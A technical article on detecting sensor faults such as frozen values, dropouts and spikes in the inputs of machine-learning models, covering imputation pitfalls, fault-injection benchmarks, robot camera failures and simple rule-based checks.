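# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Sensor Faults: Constant Values, Dropouts and Short Faults

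## What sensor faults look like in the data and when they count as out-of-distribution

Many machine-learning systems take their inputs from physical sensors such as thermometers, pressure gauges and accelerometers. One common type, the virtual sensor, uses several easily measured quantities to estimate one that is hard to measure. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on tasks that include estimating heart rate from a wrist device, a battery's remaining charge from its current, voltage and temperature, and tyre temperature from a car's controls and motion. The input is a table, called a window, with a row for each of the last T time steps and a column, or channel, for each sensor. The output is a single number.

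When a sensor fails, the table still has the right shape, so such a model still computes a number from it, often a plausible one. Brandt and colleagues give an example in which a constant offset on one of six wrist sensors caused large errors in the heart-rate estimate. Fault rates vary widely between installations. In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan examined four data sets from real deployments and found that less than 0.01% of the samples were faulty in one six-month record and close to 20% in a three-month one.

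One defence against sensor faults is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which runs beside the model, scores how much each input differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "OOD detection" broadly, to include anomaly, novelty and outlier detection. It lists sensor faults among the causes of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the probability of each correct answer given the input, stays the same. A thermometer stuck at 18 °C fits that definition only in part. A reading of 18 °C no longer indicates that the temperature is 18 °C, as it did in training, so p(y|x) changes too, which makes the fault harmful. The fault can also be hard to detect, because if 18 °C was a common reading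 in training, the distribution of single readings may look much as it did before.

### Two thermometers

Suppose thermometers A and B hang in the same room. In the training data, both average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and their readings have a correlation of 0.9. Engineers usually standardise each channel before it reaches a model by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. Here 22 °C becomes +1, 18 °C becomes −1, and 20 °C becomes 0. On that scale, the best linear guess of A is 0.9 times B, and its error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44.

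The table shows one reading a minute for six minutes as the room warms up. Each fault in A starts at minute 3, except the short fault, which affects only the reading at minute 4.

| Readings in °C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, healthy | 17.7 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| A, healthy | 17.8 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 22.0 |
| A, frozen | 17.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
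| A, stuck at the top of its range | 17.8 | 18.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| A, short fault | 17.8 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 22.0 |
| A, dropout | 17.8 | 18.0 | – | – | – | 22.0 |

### Constant faults, short faults and short circuits

Write x(t) for the reading that a healthy sensor would give at time t, and y(t) for the reading that arrives. A constant fault that begins at time t₀ and lasts d steps is then

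y(t) = c for t₀ ≤ t < t₀ + d, and y(t) = x(t) otherwise.

*Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on finding faulty sensors in smart homes, defines the stuck-at fault this way and allows c to lie inside or outside the sensor's operating range. A frozen value is the special case c = x(t₀ − 1), the last good reading. Older work often uses a narrower definition. For Sharma and colleagues, a CONSTANT fault is a run of readings that are very high or very low compared with normal ones. Their example is a lake chlorophyll sensor that began to report four to five times the true concentration because of a fault in its analogue-to-digital converter. A detector that does well on CONSTANT faults in this sense has been tested only on the easy ones. Brandt and colleagues place their stuck values between the training mean and three standard deviations above it, so most of them fall among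 ordinary readings.

A short fault adds a jump j(t) to the true reading for one sample or a few:

y(t) = x(t) + j(t) for t₀ ≤ t < t₀ + d, with d small.

Borhani and colleagues call a single bad reading an outlier and use "spike" only for several bad readings in a row. Sharma and colleagues use SHORT to mean a sharp change between two successive readings, such as when one humidity sample is about three times as high as its neighbours.

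Researchers size the jump differently. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, add up to 7.5 training standard deviations at one time step. For thermometer A, this is up to 15 °C and gives the 35.1 in the table. Sharma and colleagues instead replace a reading v with v + f·v, where f ranges from 1.5 to 10, because this requires no knowledge of the normal range. This works for chlorophyll concentration, which has a natural zero, but for temperature the result depends on the unit. With f = 1.5, a reading of 0.2 °C rises by 0.3 °C, while the same reading in kelvin rises by about 410 K.

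The "short" in SHORT refers to duration, not to a short circuit, which is an unintended electrical connection. A lasting short circuit usually drives the reading to one end of the sensor's range and holds it there. If A can report from −40 to 60 °C, the result is the row of 60.0s, a constant fault. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, call a sensor saturated when it hits its upper or lower bound and can no longer measure correctly, and call a fault hard-over when the output rises above the maximum threshold. An intermittent short circuit, from a loose wire for instance, produces a different pattern. Sharma and colleagues cite two field studies that traced abnormally large or small readings to short-circuited connections, and those readings resembled SHORT faults or bursts of noise. A short circuit can therefore produce either pattern, and a detector has only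 the readings as input.

### Dropouts and the values that stand in for them

In a dropout, no reading arrives. Borhani and colleagues call a sensor shutdown a fail-stop fault, as opposed to a fault in which the sensor keeps running but sends wrong data. Most models and detectors cannot handle missing values. *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (Dietterich and Zemicheal, 2018) points out that standard methods assume every feature is present. So some software fills the gap first, and often nobody thinks of that software as part of the detector.

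| What the software writes for A | In °C | Standardised | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap marker | none | none | nothing, if the training data had no gaps |
| Zero, before standardising | 0.0 | −10 | a value stuck far out of range |
| Zero, after standardising | 20.0 | 0 | a value stuck at the average |
| Training mean | 20.0 | 0 | a value stuck at the average |
| Last value | 18.0 | −1 | a frozen sensor |

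A gap filled with zero is hard to detect if the zero is written after the data are standardised, because it then equals the mean and looks like an ordinary reading. A zero written in degrees puts A ten standard deviations below its mean, and almost any detector will notice it. *Path Imputation Strategies for Signature Models of Irregular Time Series* (2020) fills gaps at the start of a series with 0 and notes that for standardised data this is also the mean.

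Even in raw units, a zero can be a normal reading. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, simulate dropouts in a computer-controlled lunar lander by setting randomly chosen state variables to zero, and expect the result to be strongly out-of-distribution. But two of the lander's eight variables record whether a leg touches the ground. These are already zero while the lander is in the air, so setting them to zero then changes nothing. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in count data, where a zero can be a real observation or a missing one.

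Forward filling, which replaces each missing value with the last recorded one, makes missing data look like a stuck sensor. Windmann and colleagues use it to build both their stuck-sensor and missing-data scenarios. The stuck-sensor scenario freezes some channels, each over its own stretch of time, while the missing-data scenario freezes all channels over the same stretch. Within a single channel the values are identical, so a detector that reads only those values cannot tell a lost radio link from a jammed sensor. The pipeline in *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) loses the same distinction because it forward-fills missing values before the detector scores the data.

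Dropouts can still be found after gaps are filled if the data also record which readings were missing. The software package in *Benchmark time series data sets for PyTorch* (2022) offers a mask that marks which readings arrived, along with channels for elapsed time. Filling changes neither, so the mask can be used to find dropouts without any statistics.

Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, measured how much the choice of replacement for missing readings affects models that forecast the electric current in the plasma of MAST, a British fusion experiment. When Gupta deleted half of all readings at random, the error of an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, rose by 57% with zeros in their place and by about 0% with the last value carried forward.

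In another test, the last quarter of each window was missing, and Gupta counted how often the forecast warned of a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma. The LSTM warned of none of the 50 disruptions when the gap was filled with zeros, 48 with the last observed value, and all 50 with the training mean. The last result is suspect because every run in the test ended in a disruption, so a model that always raised the alarm would also have scored 50.

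### Four ways for an input to be abnormal

Some readings are abnormal on their own. The 60.0 and 35.1 in the first table are far from any value in the training data, and so is a dropout recorded as 0 °C. A detector that checks one value at a time can find them.

The frozen trace contains no such value. Each 18.0 is one standard deviation below the mean, and if the readings follow a bell curve, about a third of healthy readings are further from the mean. The fault shows in the sequence of readings and in the relation between the sensors. A thermometer in a warming room does not normally repeat the same reading to the tenth of a degree for five minutes. At minute 6, A is at −1 and B is at +1, and neither value is unusual alone. But when B is at +1, A should be near +0.9, so A is off by 1.9, or 4.4 times the usual prediction error.

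The mismatch, measured in the same way, grows gradually from 1.3 at minute 3 to 2.3, 3.4 and then 4.4. If the room had stayed at 18 °C, the relation would have held throughout, and only the missing flicker in A's last digit could have revealed the fault. If the software fills the dropout with the training mean, the mismatch at minute 5 is only about 1.1, although A has sent nothing for three minutes.

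The sequence of readings and the relations between sensors can also fail separately. Mittag and colleagues break the relations by shuffling some of the lander's variables across time, which leaves each variable's set of values unchanged. They also simulate a delay by replacing each observation with the complete one from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed observation is a real past state with its internal relations intact, so a detector that judges states one by one cannot detect the delay. The same is true of a communication failure that freezes A and B together at 18 °C, because the two still agree and only the sequence is wrong. Borhani and colleagues stress the opposite case, in which many faults cause no large deviation in any one sensor and show up only as broken correlations.

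Faults can also appear as missing readings, which show most clearly that data is abnormal only relative to the training data. In 300 runs of the MAST experiment, Gupta found that two instruments were missing an average of 14 to 15% of their readings, in a block at the start of the run. The missing share was the same for both instruments in every run because they share a trigger that sometimes fires late. A model trained on these runs would have many examples of this shared gap in its training data. A gap in only one of the two instruments would be more unusual, even though fewer readings would be missing.

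Training data can also contain constant runs. Windmann and colleagues forward-filled gaps of up to 24 hours in a Beijing air-pollution series before splitting it into training and test data. A detector fitted to a series prepared this way may learn to treat a day of identical hourly readings as normal.

An abnormal input doesn't necessarily mean a broken sensor, either. If someone opens a window, A may drop by several degrees in a minute, and a rule that flags sharp changes will classify that as a fault. B will drop too, which is the best reason to compare the two. Jombo and colleagues consider distinguishing sensor faults from real faults in the machine to be the most significant challenge in the field.

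### Scores, thresholds and measures

Most OOD detectors learn from clean data alone, since nobody can collect examples of every fault in advance. Mittag and colleagues fit each of their eight detectors to thirty undisturbed flights. For the threshold, most of the detectors use a high percentile of the scores on clean data, and one uses the maximum score on clean flights held back from fitting. This choice sets the false alarm rate in advance, provided that conditions do not change. A threshold at the 99th percentile gives one false alarm per hundred clean inputs, or about 14 a day at one input a minute.

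The score is the mismatch between A and B. The frozen sensor produces scores of 1.3, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.4 in minutes 3 to 6. We assume that five clean minutes from other days gave scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.5.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The faulty score is higher in 17 of the 20 pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.85. AUROC is sometimes below 0.5. For example, if a detector scores A by its distance from the training mean, a dropout filled with that mean scores zero, lower than almost every healthy reading.

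FPR95 is the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. With only four faulty scores, the threshold must catch all four, so it drops to 1.3. Two of the five clean scores exceed it, so the FPR95 is 40%. Operators can't set a threshold this way in practice because they would need the scores of faults that haven't happened yet.

Detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm. With the threshold set at the highest clean score, 2.5, a fault that began at minute 3 triggers the alarm at minute 5, so the delay is two minutes.

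Measures of detection performance can be misleading for time series because some scores rise during a recording even when nothing is wrong, which makes a fault injected halfway through seem easy to detect. Mittag and colleagues guard against this by comparing each faulty score with clean scores from the same time step. With this correction, one of their detectors that had looked strong fell to an AUROC of 0.539.

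A missed fault is recorded here as an alarm at the last step, so missing a fault that starts at step 166 of a full 500-step flight counts as a delay of about 333 steps. The average delay therefore combines late alarms with missed faults. A detector that alarms at every step would have zero delay, so the delay means little without the false-alarm rate.

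## Injecting faults at graded severity and measuring the damage to models

Recordings of real sensor faults rarely include what the sensor should have read. Researchers therefore often add a fault to a clean recording, a method known as fault injection. They then know exactly when the fault begins and which sensor it affects, and can compare the same model's errors on the clean and faulty versions. Injection also supplies faults that few recordings contain. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that public driving data with labelled sensor problems cover mostly bad weather and few hardware or software failures.

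Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how injected faults affect models. Windmann and colleagues released SensorFault-Bench in May for models that forecast sensor readings, and Brandt and colleagues released MuViS-C in September for virtual sensors. Both help show which faults a detector most needs to catch, although, unlike OOD-RL-Bench, they don't test detectors.

### One injection, step by step

One task in SensorFault-Bench uses air-quality data from Beijing. The model receives 96 hourly readings from 12 channels and forecasts the concentration of fine particles for the next six hours. To inject a stuck sensor, the software goes through these steps:

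1. It draws a severity s between 0 and 1, say 0.25.
2. It chooses the channels. Wind direction is a code, which leaves 11 continuous channels, and at most half of them, rounded up to 6, may freeze. The number is 1 + ⌊s × (6 − 1)⌋, which is 2 here, and the software picks these two at random.
3. It sets the duration to ⌈s × 95⌉, or 24 hours.
4. It draws an onset for each of the two channels, between hour 2 and hour 73. This leaves an earlier reading to copy and lets the freeze fit inside the window.
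5. It copies the reading from the hour before the onset into the 24 frozen hours.
6. It leaves the target alone: the six particle concentrations from the original recording.

The model makes one forecast from the clean window and another from the altered one. Windmann and colleagues repeat this over many windows with new random draws, then divide the mean squared error on faulty inputs by the mean squared error on clean ones. A ratio of 2 means that the fault doubled the mean squared error.

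The software leaves the target unchanged because a broken instrument does not change the air. If the software froze the target too, a model that repeated the stuck value would look accurate.

### Two meanings of severity

Both benchmarks grade the severity of a stuck sensor from 0 to 1, but severity controls something different in each. In MuViS-C, a "hard fault" of severity s holds the channel at 3s training standard deviations above its mean for the whole window, so severity changes only the distance from the mean. Even at s = 0, the channel carries no information because it stays at its mean.

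In SensorFault-Bench, the stuck value is always the last good reading. Severity s determines how many channels freeze and for how long, from zero to all but the first reading in the window. In a data set of 862 road sensors, 216 sensors freeze at s = 0.5 and 431 at s = 1.

These two definitions can rank the same detectors in opposite orders. The six healthy readings of thermometer A from the earlier example can show this, with a training mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Three simple scores are the largest distance from the mean, the largest step between successive readings, and the longest run of equal readings.

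| Fault in A | Readings in °C | Largest distance (standard deviations) | Largest step (°C) | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8, 18.0, 18.9, 20.1, 21.2, 22.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| MuViS-C, s = 0.2 | 21.2 six times | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| MuViS-C, s = 0.6 | 23.6 six times | 1.8 | 0 | 6 |
| SensorFault-Bench, s = 0.2 | 17.8, 18.0, 18.0, 20.1, 21.2, 22.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| SensorFault-Bench, s = 0.6 | 17.8, 18.0, 18.0, 18.0, 18.0, 22.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4 |
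| SensorFault-Bench, s = 1 | 17.8 six times | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

At a severity of 0.6, the distance score detects the MuViS-C fault, at 1.8 compared with 1.1 for the healthy window. The step score misses it because a channel that never changes has no steps. Only the step score detects the SensorFault-Bench fault, more than tripling when the sensor recovers and its reading jumps to 22.0. The distance score is the same as for the healthy window because the frozen value is an earlier reading from the sensor.

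More severe faults aren't always easier to detect. At s = 1 the freeze lasts until the end of the window, so there is no jump back and the step score falls to zero. A run of equal readings is a useful sign under both definitions, but at s = 0.2 in SensorFault-Bench the run is only two readings long, which is common in a healthy thermometer.

MuViS-C alters one channel at a time, so a detector that predicts one sensor's readings from the others always has healthy inputs. In SensorFault-Bench, many of those other sensors may also be frozen. A detector's average score over all severities on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other.

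### Damage to virtual sensors

MuViS-C contains nine data sets from six fields. Besides heart rate, battery charge and tyre temperature, the models estimate air pollution, a concentration in a simulated chemical plant and the sideways speed of racing cars. Brandt and colleagues tested nine models: XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees; four neural networks, including a transformer called TST; and three variants of TST that they had trained to withstand faults.

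They applied each of ten fault modes to each channel at 20 severities, from 0.05 to 1. They then divided the average root mean squared error on the faulty inputs by the error on clean inputs, so a value of 1.5 in the table means that the error rose by half. Each figure is a geometric mean over the nine data sets, and the last column also averages over the nine models. ModernTCN is a convolutional network.

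| Fault mode | Effect at full severity | XGBoost | ModernTCN | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | shrinks distances from the mean to 40% | 1.047 | 1.177 | 1.073 |
| Hard trimming | holds every reading at the mean | 1.089 | 1.327 | 1.134 |
| Outliers | adds jumps of up to 3 standard deviations to 30% of readings | 1.067 | 1.298 | 1.189 |
| Growing scaling | multiplies readings by a factor that rises from 1 to 3 | 1.143 | 1.729 | 1.289 |
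| Quadratic drift | adds an offset that rises to 3 standard deviations, slowly at first | 1.338 | 1.863 | 1.451 |
| Scaling | multiplies readings by 3 | 1.216 | 2.315 | 1.460 |
| Noise | adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 | 1.255 | 2.339 | 1.547 |
| Linear drift | adds an offset that rises steadily to 3 standard deviations | 1.396 | 2.148 | 1.552 |
| Bias | adds 3 standard deviations | 1.548 | 2.978 | 1.809 |
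| Hard fault | holds every reading 3 standard deviations above the mean | 1.634 | 3.238 | 1.922 |

Hard faults did the most damage, raising the error by 92% on average, compared with 7% for soft trimming. They were the worst mode for seven of the nine models. Outliers, the closest match to short faults, raised the error by only 19%, even though at full severity they affected almost a third of the readings in the window. A single spike would presumably do less. For virtual sensors like these, missing a constant fault does much more damage than missing a short one.

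A channel stuck at an ordinary value can still harm a model's accuracy. Brandt and colleagues ran a separate test at s = 0, with the channel stuck at its training mean. The error rose by 36% for XGBoost and 72% for TST, and it more than doubled for ModernTCN. These increases are about half as large as the same models' averages over all the hard faults.

The damage also depends on how much a model had gained from its sensors. On the battery data, every model's error at least doubled, while on the chemical-plant data, six of the nine models stayed within 1% of their clean error. XGBoost's clean error was about three quarters of the error from always guessing the training mean on the plant data, but only about a tenth on the battery data, so it had less accuracy to lose on the plant data. The plant also has 33 channels, so each one probably matters less.

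For the same reason, a relative error can make a poor model look good. ModernTCN had the lowest clean error on six of the nine data sets but the largest relative damage overall. On heart rate, its average error with faults was 5.3 beats per minute, more than twice its clean error but far below the next-best model's 9.7.

Averaging over severities can also hide failures at low severity. Every model did worse than a constant guess for at least one combination of fault and channel. On tyre temperature, XGBoost did so at 0.05, the lowest severity tested.

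### Damage to forecasts from frozen and missing readings

Windmann and colleagues tested seven forecasting models on four data sets with eight kinds of fault. Stuck sensors and missing data did the most harm when a model had to forecast every channel. When the models forecast seven readings from an electricity transformer 96 hours ahead, stuck sensors were the worst fault for five models and missing data for the other two.

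Faults caused the largest proportional increase in error for Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecaster used without further training. Stuck sensors multiplied its squared error by 1.448. The worst fault for a GRU, a small recurrent network, multiplied its squared error by only 1.064. But the GRU had the highest clean error of the seven models, and with faults the two had nearly equal errors, at 0.718 for Chronos-2 and 0.707 for the GRU.

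The result changed when the models had to forecast only one of the seven channels, the transformer's oil temperature. With the same inputs, faults and 96-hour horizon, the worst fault for every forecaster was either added noise or attenuation, which shrinks the signal. Whether frozen sensors do the most damage therefore depends partly on what the model has to predict.

Frozen and missing readings again did the most damage on the road-traffic data, where the models also forecast every channel. Training on related faults, including short bursts of forward-filled readings, reduced that damage in all three training runs. On the Beijing data and on data from a wind turbine, the same training helped in some runs and hurt in others.

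These figures are not comparable with those from MuViS-C. A rise of 1.448 in squared error is a rise of only about 1.20 in root mean squared error, and the two benchmarks also differ in how long the faults last and how many channels they affect.

### Vehicle sensors and robot cameras

For cars, the inputs are images and point clouds instead of columns of numbers. In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit with 94 injection routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and 26 for radar. Faults that vary in strength have four levels, from mild to extreme, with presets specific to each fault. Delayed data, for example, arrives 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames late. A delay of 8 frames is 0.8 seconds for a camera that takes ten frames a second, but 2 seconds for a radar that takes four.

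The toolkit injects faults in bursts of successive frames and can leave clean frames before and after them. Some faults can grow from mild to extreme during a run. A log records the fault, the affected part and the severity for every frame, so researchers could use it to measure detection rates and delays. So far, Possenti and colleagues have illustrated the faults on single frames, without measuring their effect on any driving model.

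In the toolkit, the same software crash can also produce different faults in the data, depending on the sensor. For a camera, the toolkit repeats the last good image, which is a frozen value. For a lidar or a radar, it delivers an empty point cloud or a frame of zeros, which is a dropout.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared these two outcomes in robots. It tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. In simulation, one camera overlooked the scene and another sat on the arm's wrist. During each fault, one camera either supplied black images or repeated the image from the moment the fault began.

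Both faults caused most attempts to fail, but frozen images led to more violent failures. The table gives the results when the wrist camera failed at the start, over 150 attempts per condition.

| Share of attempts | π0.5, black | π0.5, frozen | GR00T, black | GR00T, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 21.3% | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps | 0% | 36.0% | 3.3% | 28.0% |
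| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 38.0% | 3.3% | 82.0% |

The timing also differed. Black images could change the direction of the arm's movement immediately. With a frozen wrist camera, commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as normal commands for the first 20 steps, or one second. After 50 steps, their direction was almost unrelated to that of normal commands. This is probably because the old image remains a good guide until the arm has moved away from the position it shows.

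Because of this delay, a monitor that catches a frozen wrist camera within a second can act before the arm's behaviour changes much, but one that watches only the commands has almost nothing to detect during that second. A single frozen image is also harder to recognise as a fault than a black one because it looks like any other photograph, and freezing was usually the more dangerous fault in these tests.

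Black images were worse than frozen ones in one respect, which was dropped objects. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts with black images and 2.0% with frozen ones, though that is only six drops against three. The risk was much clearer in versions of the models without data on the arm's own position. When the wrist image was black, these versions dropped the object in 28.7% of attempts for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T.

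Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded in all ten with working cameras, in nine when the scene camera's image was black, in five when that image was frozen, and in none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. Frozen images had brought the simulated arm closer to its joint limits, but they did not do so consistently on the real arm.

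### What a reliable alarm makes possible

If an alarm identifies the broken sensor, software can replace its readings before they reach the model. The simplest replacement is the sensor's mean in the training data. Brandt and colleagues tested this on TST and on a version they trained with randomly chosen sensors set to their means, so that it learned to work without them. The table compares the relative errors when a stuck sensor goes undetected with those when the mean replaces its readings.

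| Model | Stuck sensor, no alarm | Channel replaced by its mean |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.634 | 1.358 |
| ModernTCN | 3.238 | 2.068 |
| TST | 2.526 | 1.718 |
| TST trained with masked sensors | 1.725 | 1.034 |

Masked training alone was not enough, because an undetected stuck sensor still raised the error by 73%. When the fault was detected and the channel was replaced, the increase was only 3%. The last column also shows the effect of a false alarm, since replacing a healthy channel produces the same input as replacing a broken one. A false alarm raises the ordinary TST's error by 72% and the masked version's by 3%, so the masked version can be used with a much more sensitive detector.

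However, masked training increased the TST's error on clean heart-rate data to 12.1 beats per minute, against 6.9 for the ordinary version. After a replacement, the masked version's error was 13.2 and the ordinary version's was 15.1. An operator with both could use the ordinary model until an alarm and the masked one afterwards. On this data set, ModernTCN would be a better choice than either. Its error after a replacement was 8.2, although that is more than three times its clean error.

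Replacing a failed sensor's readings with the mean can also do harm in models that share information between sensors. Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) studied this in networks of road-traffic sensors in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*. They switched off up to half the sensors, replaced their readings with the mean, and measured forecast error only for the sensors that still worked.

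In a network of 358 sensors, a model that combined all the sensors started with a 42.9% lower error than a model that treated each sensor separately. With half the sensors off, its error was 7.4% higher, because it was mixing the values substituted for those sensors into the forecasts for healthy ones.

Estimating the missing readings from the working sensors with a linear regression cut the error by 38.5% compared with using the mean. Shabanpour and colleagues then trained their model to predict the missing sensors' embeddings directly. An embedding is the list of numbers the model makes from each sensor's history before it combines the sensors. This training cut the error by another 13.9% and preserved almost all of the original advantage, leaving it at 42.0% with half the sensors off.

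The method depends on a correct list of failed sensors. When Shabanpour and colleagues withheld the list from the same trained model, its error rose by 33.4%. A monitoring system can easily list sensors that stop transmitting, but a stuck sensor keeps transmitting, so a fault detector has to find it. The detector must identify the individual sensor, which a single score for the whole window can't do.

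Replacing a faulty camera's embeddings can make a robot succeed more often but also make it less safe. Suh and colleagues replaced them with their averages over normal training images. For π0.5 with a black scene camera, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of attempts in which the arm disturbed other objects rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that black images had made the arm move less, and that the average embedding made it move as if the camera were working. For frozen cameras, the same replacement reduced unwanted contact, disturbed objects and excessive joint speed. The right response to an alarm therefore depends on the type of fault as well as the sensor that failed.

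### Should a monitor flag faults or errors?

Many faults do little harm, so a monitor may not need to flag them all. One view is that a monitor exists to protect the model's output and should raise an alarm only when that output is likely to be wrong. The chemical-plant data support this view, because an alarm for every fault would often interrupt operators over a change of less than 1% in the model's error. People who receive many pointless alarms tend to ignore the important ones. A monitor that flags likely errors in the output should also catch the model's mistakes on healthy inputs, which a fault detector is designed to let through.

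The main difficulty is that nobody can see a virtual sensor's error while the sensor is running, because the true value is hard to measure. A monitor can estimate the error only from indirect signs, and there may be no such signs when a model receives a plausible stuck value.

Harm can also come later than the fault. A thermometer frozen at 18 °C causes no error while the room stays at 18 °C, and the robot with the frozen wrist camera behaved almost normally for a second. If a monitor raises an alarm only after an error occurs, the operator learns of the fault too late to prevent that error.

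Which faults count as harmful also depends on the model. On the tyre data in MuViS-C, the same set of faults multiplied the error of xLSTM-Mixer, a recurrent network, by 1.18 and that of ModernTCN by 4.8. If engineers replaced one model with the other, the list of faults worth flagging would change even though the sensor faults were the same. Other software and people may also rely on those sensors, so a fault that barely affects the model could still matter.

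A robot can complete a task and still make mistakes along the way. When the scene camera's image was black, Suh and colleagues' real robot completed nine of its ten tasks, but in two of those nine it touched something it should not have.

The choice also affects detectors' scores. An alarm for a harmless frozen sensor is correct if the test counts faults but a false alarm if it counts errors, so the same detector can rank high in one test and low in the other.

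The two aims call for different actions. An operator deciding whether to send someone to repair a sensor needs to know whether it is broken, regardless of the model's current error, and can usually wait a few minutes for a more certain answer. Stopping a machine is expensive, so it requires evidence that harm is likely. Switching to a model trained with masked sensors has little downside, so any credible sign of a fault is enough to justify it.

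The case for flagging the fault itself is strong for constant faults, because the harm may begin as soon as the true value changes, and weaker for an isolated short fault, which ends after a few samples. Logging the short fault may be enough unless the spike could trigger an immediate action.

### Limits of injection

Most injection tests use one fault at a time. MuViS-C alters a single sensor, SensorFault-Bench uses a single kind of fault per test, and the vehicle toolkit allows at most one fault per frame, although some of its routines combine two causes. But real faults can share a cause; Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature sensor. A detector that compares sensors could do well in MuViS-C and still fail on that buoy.

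Injecting a fault into a recording cannot change how the system behaved. Suppose thermometer A controls a heater and gets stuck at 18 °C while the target is 20 °C. The heater would stay on, the room would become too hot, and thermometer B would show it. In an old recording with the same fault injected, B still shows the comfortable temperature that the working thermostat maintained. The recording therefore understates both the damage and the gap between A and B, a gap that would make the fault easier to detect. Only tests in which the system acts on the faulty readings, like those with the robot arms, can show these effects.

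The severity scales have no fixed physical meaning. Windmann and colleagues chose their upper limits to make data sets comparable, and they warn that faults of equal severity may not be equally serious in different sensors. Published offsets for aerospace sensors alone range from 1.2% to 60% of the normal value. Possenti and colleagues have not yet calibrated their four levels against damaged sensors. Scores on these scales can help to compare models, but an operator needs recordings of a particular installation's own faults to estimate how often and how badly it will fail.

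The clean data may contain faults too. In the Beijing data, forward-filled gaps account for 1.34% of the values the models had to forecast. For those hours, a forecast that repeats an old value may look better than it should.

Finally, some injections leave out the start of the fault. A hard fault in MuViS-C fills the whole window, so a test on these windows cannot measure detection delay. SensorFault-Bench includes an onset but draws a new fault for every window, so no fault continues from one window to the next. Measuring detection delay requires a long recording in which a fault begins at a known time and persists, as in the bursts of the vehicle toolkit.

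## Rules and window statistics on a single sensor

The simplest detectors work on one sensor at a time and need no trained model. Each takes a few lines of code, and some catch a fault at its first bad reading. Ocean scientists still rely on them. A manual from the US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS, 2020) requires a range check for temperature and salinity sensors and strongly recommends checks for spikes, fast changes and flat lines.

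### Six simple tests

The table lists six tests with limits that might suit thermometer A, which reports once a minute and averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| Test | Alarm when | Faults it catches | Harmless causes of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | a reading is below 12 °C or above 28 °C | values stuck far from normal, large spikes, dropouts recorded as 0 °C | a heatwave |
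| Rate of change | a reading differs from the last by more than 2 °C | spikes, the jump to a distant stuck value | someone opens a window |
| Repetition | the last five readings are equal | frozen and stuck values, dropouts filled with one value | a steady room, a coarse digital scale |
| Low variance | the last ten readings have a standard deviation below 0.1 °C | the same faults, even with slight electrical noise | a steady room |
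| Timestamp | no reading arrives for 90 seconds | dropouts | a sensor that transmits only when its reading changes |
| Message counter | a message's number isn't one more than the last | lost and repeated messages | a sensor restarts |

The range test catches the sensor stuck at 60.0 °C and the spike of 35.1 °C immediately, but it misses the frozen sensor.

The rate test raises two alarms for the spike, one on the way up and one on the way down. For the sensor stuck at 60.0 °C it raises only one, at the jump, so the software has to keep that alarm active until someone clears it. A frozen sensor triggers the test only if it recovers with a jump, by which time the fault is over. Some spike tests flag a reading only if it differs sharply from both its neighbours. This distinguishes a spike from a lasting step, but it delays the alarm by one reading and can't be applied if a neighbour is missing.

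When a signal changes slowly, the rate test can also find spikes that stay within the normal range. Suppose each reading has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before. The standard deviation of the change between readings is then √(2 × (1 − 0.95)), or 0.32, times that of the readings themselves. For thermometer A, this is 0.63 °C. A spike from 20 to 24 °C is only two standard deviations from the mean, but the jump is more than six times the standard deviation of the change.

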